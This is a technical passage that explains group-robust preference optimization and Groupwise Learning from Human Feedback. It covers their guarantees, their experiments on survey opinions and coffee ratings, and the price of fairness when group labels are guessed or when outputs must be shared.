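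Averaged over many draws, the logarithm of a group's weight grows in proportion to its average loss, regardless of the group's size. If the average losses stayed at 0.6 for the small group and 0.4 for the large one, the small group's weight relative to the large group's would double about every 35 steps. In practice, the extra weight lowers the small group's loss, so its relative weight grows more slowly and may start to fall.

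Ramesh and colleagues prove that this procedure converges for a log-linear policy, such as one produced by training only the last layer of a language model. After T steps, the gap between the worst-group loss of the averaged parameters and the lowest possible value is at most proportional to 1/√T. The bound also depends on the smallest group's share of the data. If that share is 1 percent, the same guarantee requires 50 times as many steps as with two equal groups.

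### Why the groups need not conflict

The derivation above makes only the loss robust. Ramesh and colleagues also consider making the policy objective robust, by maximizing reward minus KL penalty for the group where that difference is lowest. They prove that the usual formula, with each group's own reward in it, still gives an optimal policy. DPO's link between rewards and policies therefore does not change, and neither does the group-robust loss.

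This result follows from the absence of conflict. By the loss formula in an earlier section, group g's score with the penalty included is

β log Z_g − β KL(policy for group g, best policy for group g)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. If the prompt includes the group, the developer can make the KL term zero for every group, which maximizes the lowest score and every weighted average of the scores. The price of fairness is then zero in the training objective. With a shared policy, the KL term can be zero for every group only if all the groups have the same best policy.

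Ordinary DPO with group labels would also find this policy, given enough data, capacity and training. The worst-group objective is less reliable in one respect, because it doesn't require the better-off groups to do as well as they could. Brodkey and colleagues point out that a group whose loss is below the highest may still be far from its own lowest possible loss.

For example, suppose that on every pair the first group's annotators choose the same response 90 percent of the time, while the second group's do so only 60 percent of the time. Even a perfect policy has a loss of 0.325 for the first group and 0.673 for the second, because it can't predict which annotators will deviate. The higher of the two losses therefore can't fall below 0.673, but it reaches this minimum once the policy fits the second group perfectly and predicts the first group's usual choice with a probability of just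 51.3 percent. The second group's higher loss also keeps raising its weight, which slows training on the first group. A high loss can mean that a group is badly served, but it can also mean that its annotators disagree among themselves.

### Synthetic tests

Ramesh and colleagues first tested the method on two artificial groups. A situation consisted of two numbers, the policy chose one of eight actions, and the training data held 300 comparisons. The policy was log-linear with four parameters. There were three scenarios:

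- One group supplied 80 percent of the data and the other 20 percent.
- The groups were equally large, but one compared actions that were far apart and the other compared neighbouring actions, which are harder to tell apart.
- The groups differed in both respects.

Ramesh and colleagues compared the group-robust method with ordinary training and with importance sampling, which gives each comparison a weight inversely proportional to its group's size. They used two losses, DPO's and the one from identity preference optimization (IPO). The IPO loss penalizes the squared difference between a fixed target, h = 1/(2β), and the gap between the preferred and rejected responses. It is meant to keep the gap from growing ever larger, as it can under DPO when each pair has only one recorded choice.

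Averaged over 20 runs, the group-robust methods had the lowest worst-group loss in all three scenarios. They also had the lowest worst-group reward error, which is the gap between the best action's reward and the reward of the action the policy prefers. Their advantage over importance sampling was small when the groups differed only in size, which importance sampling already corrects for, and larger when one group's comparisons were also harder.

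These two groups value every action identically. The reward is a weighted sum of four features, two built from cosines and two from sines, and both groups give each cosine feature a weight of 1 and each sine feature a weight of 3. The groups differ only in the order in which the features appear, so the correct parameters are (1, 3, 1, 3) for the first group and (3, 1, 3, 1) for the second. The policy has only one set of four parameters. A policy with a separate set for each group could serve both perfectly.

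The test therefore isolates competition for data and model capacity. Even so, in the third scenario with the IPO loss, raising χ in the previous section's mixed objective, which shifts weight from the average loss to the highest loss, lowered the worst group's loss but raised the average loss. Because the groups' interests were identical, a model with more parameters would have removed this trade-off.

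In one variation of the test, both groups had the same features but weighted them differently. The policy could not see the group and the groups disagreed, so this variation tests a shared policy. When one group's comparisons were harder, group-robust DPO had the lowest worst-group reward error. Group-robust IPO, however, had a lower worst-group loss than ordinary IPO but a higher reward error, which Ramesh and colleagues attribute to overfitting. A lower worst-group loss therefore doesn't guarantee that the worst-off group gets better answers.

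### Survey answers from five countries

For their language model experiment, Ramesh and colleagues used Gemma-2B and GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of 2,554 survey questions. They chose five countries as groups: Nigeria (572 items), Egypt (570), India (376), China (309) and Japan (712). Each prompt named the country and asked for the opinion of people there. The preferred response was the country's most popular answer, and the rejected response was another option picked at random.

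The prompt names the country, so the model answers a different question for Egypt than for Japan, and the correct answers do not conflict. The test also measures how well the model predicts a country's majority opinion, not how satisfied people there would be with its answers. An option chosen by 51 percent of respondents counts the same as one chosen by 95 percent.

Ramesh and colleagues first trained the model to give the most popular answers, using one pass through the data. They then continued training with either ordinary IPO or group-robust IPO, and averaged the results over five runs. They used 80 percent of the items for training, 10 percent for tuning and 10 percent for testing.

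With β at 0.01, IPO's target gap is 50, so a model that hasn't moved from its reference has a loss of 50², or 2,500. Both methods reduced the worst group's test loss to about 1,600 to 2,000, and the group-robust method reduced it further. The worst group's accuracy, the share of test pairs that the trained model's implicit reward ranked correctly, was about 70 to 75 percent with both methods and higher with the group-robust one. These test results are approximate because the paper shows them in charts without printing the values.

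The charts also show each group's results:

| Measure | Groups 1, 3 and 4 | Groups 2 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before preference training | higher | lower |
| Weight during group-robust training | fell | rose |
| Test loss with group-robust IPO | lower | higher, but below ordinary IPO |

Accuracy here is the share of sampled training examples on which the model gave the preferred answer a higher probability. Before preference training, it ranged from roughly 50 to 80 percent across the five groups. After group-robust training, it was around 80 percent or higher for every group. The gap between the best-served group, group 1, and the worst-served, group 5, was also narrower than with ordinary IPO.

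If the groups are numbered in the order the paper lists the countries, groups 2 and 5 are Egypt and Japan. Both had more data than India or China, so a shortage of comparisons wouldn't explain their low scores. Ramesh and colleagues conclude that the original model found these groups' answers harder to classify. Importance sampling would not have helped in that case, because it gives the largest groups less weight per comparison.

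The paper reports no average for this test. A reader would have to calculate one from the per-group bars, choosing between equal weights and weights by country size. Even then, the result would be an average loss, and a rise in loss doesn't translate directly into a drop in satisfaction. The experiment therefore provides evidence of a worst-group gain but doesn't measure the price of fairness.

The gain itself is uncertain. The test set, one tenth of the data, has about 57 items for Egypt and 71 for Japan. An accuracy of 75 percent measured on 57 items has a standard error of almost 6 points, and repeated training runs don't reduce this error if they use the same test items. Each method also used its own best learning rate, which was twice as high for group-robust IPO as for ordinary IPO, so faster training may account for some of the gain.

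Delaney, Fu and colleagues (2024) describe a related problem in *OxonFair*, a toolkit for making classifiers fairer. They say that fairness can appear to improve without any loss of accuracy, generally because training optimized a different measure from the one later reported. In the survey test, training on the average objective with the same learning rate and selection rule would have been a more informative baseline.

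Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no significant advantage over standard training when the groups supply similar amounts of data and are about equally hard to learn. This is expected in theory, because when the policy receives the group as input, the worst-group objective has nothing to correct if the groups differ only in taste.

### Groups that overlap

A person usually belongs to several groups. Someone might be over 45, a woman and a home worker, and each of these groups might prefer different answers. With ten such groups there are up to 1,024 combinations, and a developer who trained a separate policy for each would have very little data for most of them.

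Brodkey and colleagues propose Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF), which learns from all the groups together. It applies to one prompt with a fixed list of candidate responses. Each group has its own mixture of responses and a weight. Every training user makes one comparison, as follows:

1. The algorithm combines the mixtures of all the user's groups. Groups with higher weights count for more.
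2. It draws one response from the combined mixture and a second at random from the remaining responses, and the user picks the better one.
3. The winner gets a positive score and the loser a negative one. If they had probabilities a and b in the combined mixture, the scores are b/(a + b) and −a/(a + b).
4. Each of the user's groups shifts its own mixture towards the winner, within a limit on the KL divergence from the reference model. Its weight rises if its previous mixture favoured the winner over the loser more strongly than the combined mixture did, and falls if it favoured the winner less strongly.

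An unexpected win has a larger effect. If the winner had a probability of 0.2 and the loser 0.6, the winner's score is 0.75 and the loser's is −0.25. Had the more likely response won, its score would have been only 0.25. If a group's own mixture gave the actual winner a probability of 0.5 and the loser 0.3, the group's average score is 0.5 × 0.75 − 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.3, so its weight rises. The combined mixture's average score is always zero, so it is the natural standard for comparing the groups.

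The final policy averages the policies from all the training steps. To answer a new user, it needs only the user's memberships.

### A guarantee for every group at once

With enough data, GLHF guarantees that no fixed mixture within the KL limit beats the policy by more than a small margin in any group. This extends to each group a property that Nash learning from human feedback has for the whole population.

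A single policy can in principle meet this guarantee for every group, even when the groups overlap and have different tastes. Suppose the policy uses, for each combination of group memberships, a mixture that no other mixture beats for that combination. Every group is made up of such combinations, so no fixed mixture could beat the policy on average in any group. The difficulty is learning such a policy from limited data.

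The remaining error for a group shrinks in proportion to 1/√(pT), where p is the group's share of users and T is the total number of comparisons. Reaching the same precision for a group with 1 percent of users as for the whole population therefore takes about 100 times as many total comparisons. Adding more groups raises the error bound only slightly, because the bound depends on their number only through a logarithm.

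Brodkey and colleagues then use the result about winning comparisons to bound each group's satisfaction. A group's distortion is the best average satisfaction that a fixed mixture could give it, divided by what it actually gets. This is at most the unavoidable distortion that Gölz and colleagues found for whole populations. At a sharpness of 5, that limit is 2.53, so each group is guaranteed only 39 percent of its best average.

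The guarantee is much stronger for groups whose members largely agree. Suppose a group's best fixed mixture gives its members an average of 0.8, and giving each member their favourite response would raise this to 0.85. With enough data, the loss relative to the fixed mixture is at most 1.53 times the difference of 0.05. The group's average is then guaranteed to be at least 0.723, or 90 percent of its best average. If all the members share a favourite response and the KL limit allows the policy to give it every time, the loss goes to zero. If group labels predict little about people's preferences, only the weak guarantee remains.

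GLHF's standard also differs from the maximin objective because it compares each group's satisfaction with the highest that group could get from a fixed mixture, not with other groups' satisfaction. A group that likes none of the available responses will have low satisfaction even if GLHF serves it as well as possible.

### The coffee test

Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on ratings from the Great American Coffee Taste Test, in which people tasted four coffees and scored each from 1 to 5. They set aside 375 people to help choose the groups, which left 3,369. The six groups were everyone remaining, people aged 45 or over (483), women (759), people who rated their own coffee expertise at 4 or lower (815), people with children (767) and people who worked mainly from home (1,424).

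The algorithms trained on one simulated comparison from each person in the training data, not on the ratings themselves. The higher-rated coffee won each comparison, and a coin flip settled ties. The held-out ratings measured how satisfied people would be with each policy. Every policy had to stay within a KL divergence of 0.5 from an equal mix of the four coffees, so it could give any one coffee at most about 73 percent of the time.

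The comparison covered GLHF, Nash learning, a pooled version of GLHF that puts everyone in one group, and the equal mix without any training. In a second test, Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing 16 different characters. The table shows the average distortion of the worst-served group (lower is better).

| Method | Can see the groups | Coffee | Answers about the sky |
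|---|---|---|---|
| GLHF | yes | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Pooled GLHF | no | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning | no | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Equal mix, no training | no | 1.12 | 1.74 |

Under GLHF, the worst-served group of coffee drinkers got about 93 percent of the satisfaction that its own best fixed mixture would have given it, compared with about 78 percent under Nash learning. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in distortion runs from 0.15 to 0.25. All six groups did better under GLHF, each by a statistically significant margin.

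The equal mix beat both trained policies that ignored the groups. Training those policies had raised the population's average satisfaction but lowered that of several smaller groups. This trade-off grew when Brodkey and colleagues relaxed the KL limit, as Nash learning served the population better on average but served the over-45s, women and people with less coffee expertise worse. GLHF's worst-group distortion instead improved, from 1.110 under the tightest limit to 1.072 under the loosest. Relaxing the limit is thus risky for minorities under a shared policy, but it can help them when the policy is told their group.

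GLHF also had the best result for the population as a whole. Its distortion was 0.992, compared with 1.005 for Nash learning, so average satisfaction was about 1.3 percent higher. Distortion can fall below 1 because the benchmark is a single mixture for everyone, while GLHF can give different people different coffees. The worst-served group gained too, but these gains don't show a negative price of fairness, because GLHF had information that Nash learning lacked.

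Part of GLHF's advantage might have come from choosing which coffees to compare, since Nash learning used random pairs. To check this, Brodkey and colleagues trained GLHF on the same random comparisons as Nash learning, with noisier choices at a sharpness of 4. Its worst-group distortion was 1.105, against 1.267 for Nash learning, so most of the advantage came from seeing the groups. But when choices were very noisy, at a sharpness of 1 or below, GLHF trained on random pairs did slightly worse than the untrained equal mix.

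The size of the effect depends on the test's design. Brodkey and colleagues picked some of the groups because their tastes differed from the population's, which gives a group-aware method more to gain. They also treated a rating of 1 as zero satisfaction and every further point as an equal increase. The alternatives to GLHF all ignored the groups, so the test doesn't show that GLHF is better than other group-aware methods, such as group-robust DPO. Choosing among four coffees is also far simpler than writing answers to many different prompts. The second test is closer to a language model's task, but none of its ratings came from people.

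### Guessing the group

Both methods need a user's group memberships when the model answers, as well as during training. Account settings, saved instructions or earlier conversations may reveal them, but many users will not have disclosed their age or religion. A developer could train a second model to infer the group. Delaney and colleagues do this for classifiers, setting a different decision threshold for each inferred group.

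Mistakes in these guesses bring back part of the conflict. Suppose the guess in the two-response example is correct with the same probability for both groups. The best average and maximin policies then take the chance of error into account, with these results:

| Accuracy of the guess | Best average | Maximin satisfaction, both groups | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.750 | 0.667 | 11.1% |
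| 60% | 0.750 | 0.714 | 4.8% |
| 66.7% | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0% |
| 80% | 0.850 | 0.833 | 2.0% |
| 90% | 0.925 | 0.909 | 1.7% |
| 100% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0% |

Even a guess that is only 60 percent accurate leaves the worst-off group better off than any shared policy does, although it doesn't raise the best average. The price of fairness doesn't fall steadily, because the policy that maximizes the average changes as the guesses improve. Below 66.7 percent accuracy, that policy ignores the guess and always gives A. Above 66.7 percent, it gives B to everyone the model places in the second group. At 66.7 percent, both of these policies and the maximin policy have the same average.

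In practice, a model may also guess a user's group less accurately for some groups than for others. Its error rate is likely to be highest for a small group with little training data, whose members would then often get answers meant for another group.

Even a correct label can lead the model to misjudge what a user prefers, because members of the same group can disagree. In the MultiPref data discussed earlier, two experts judging the same pair of responses disagreed about half the time. A policy given only the label "expert" has to compromise among experts, so conflict remains within the group. More detailed labels would reduce this conflict, but there would be fewer comparisons for each label.

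### Answers that everyone shares

Some outputs have to be the same for everyone, whatever the model knows about its users. All readers of a news summary get the same text, and a reply in a group chat reaches people from several groups. A developer may also decide that some responses, such as factual answers and refusals of dangerous requests, should not depend on who is asking. The two false answers about the sky in Brodkey and colleagues' test would still be false if some group preferred them.

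The full price of a shared policy applies to these outputs, but they may be only part of what the model produces. Suppose the two-response example is repeated over many similar prompts, and 30 percent of them require a common answer for both groups. On the other 70 percent, each group gets its favourite. The best average is then 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.75, or 0.925. The maximin policy gives both groups 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.667, or 0.9. The price of fairness is 2.7 percent, about a quarter of what it would be if every answer had to be shared.
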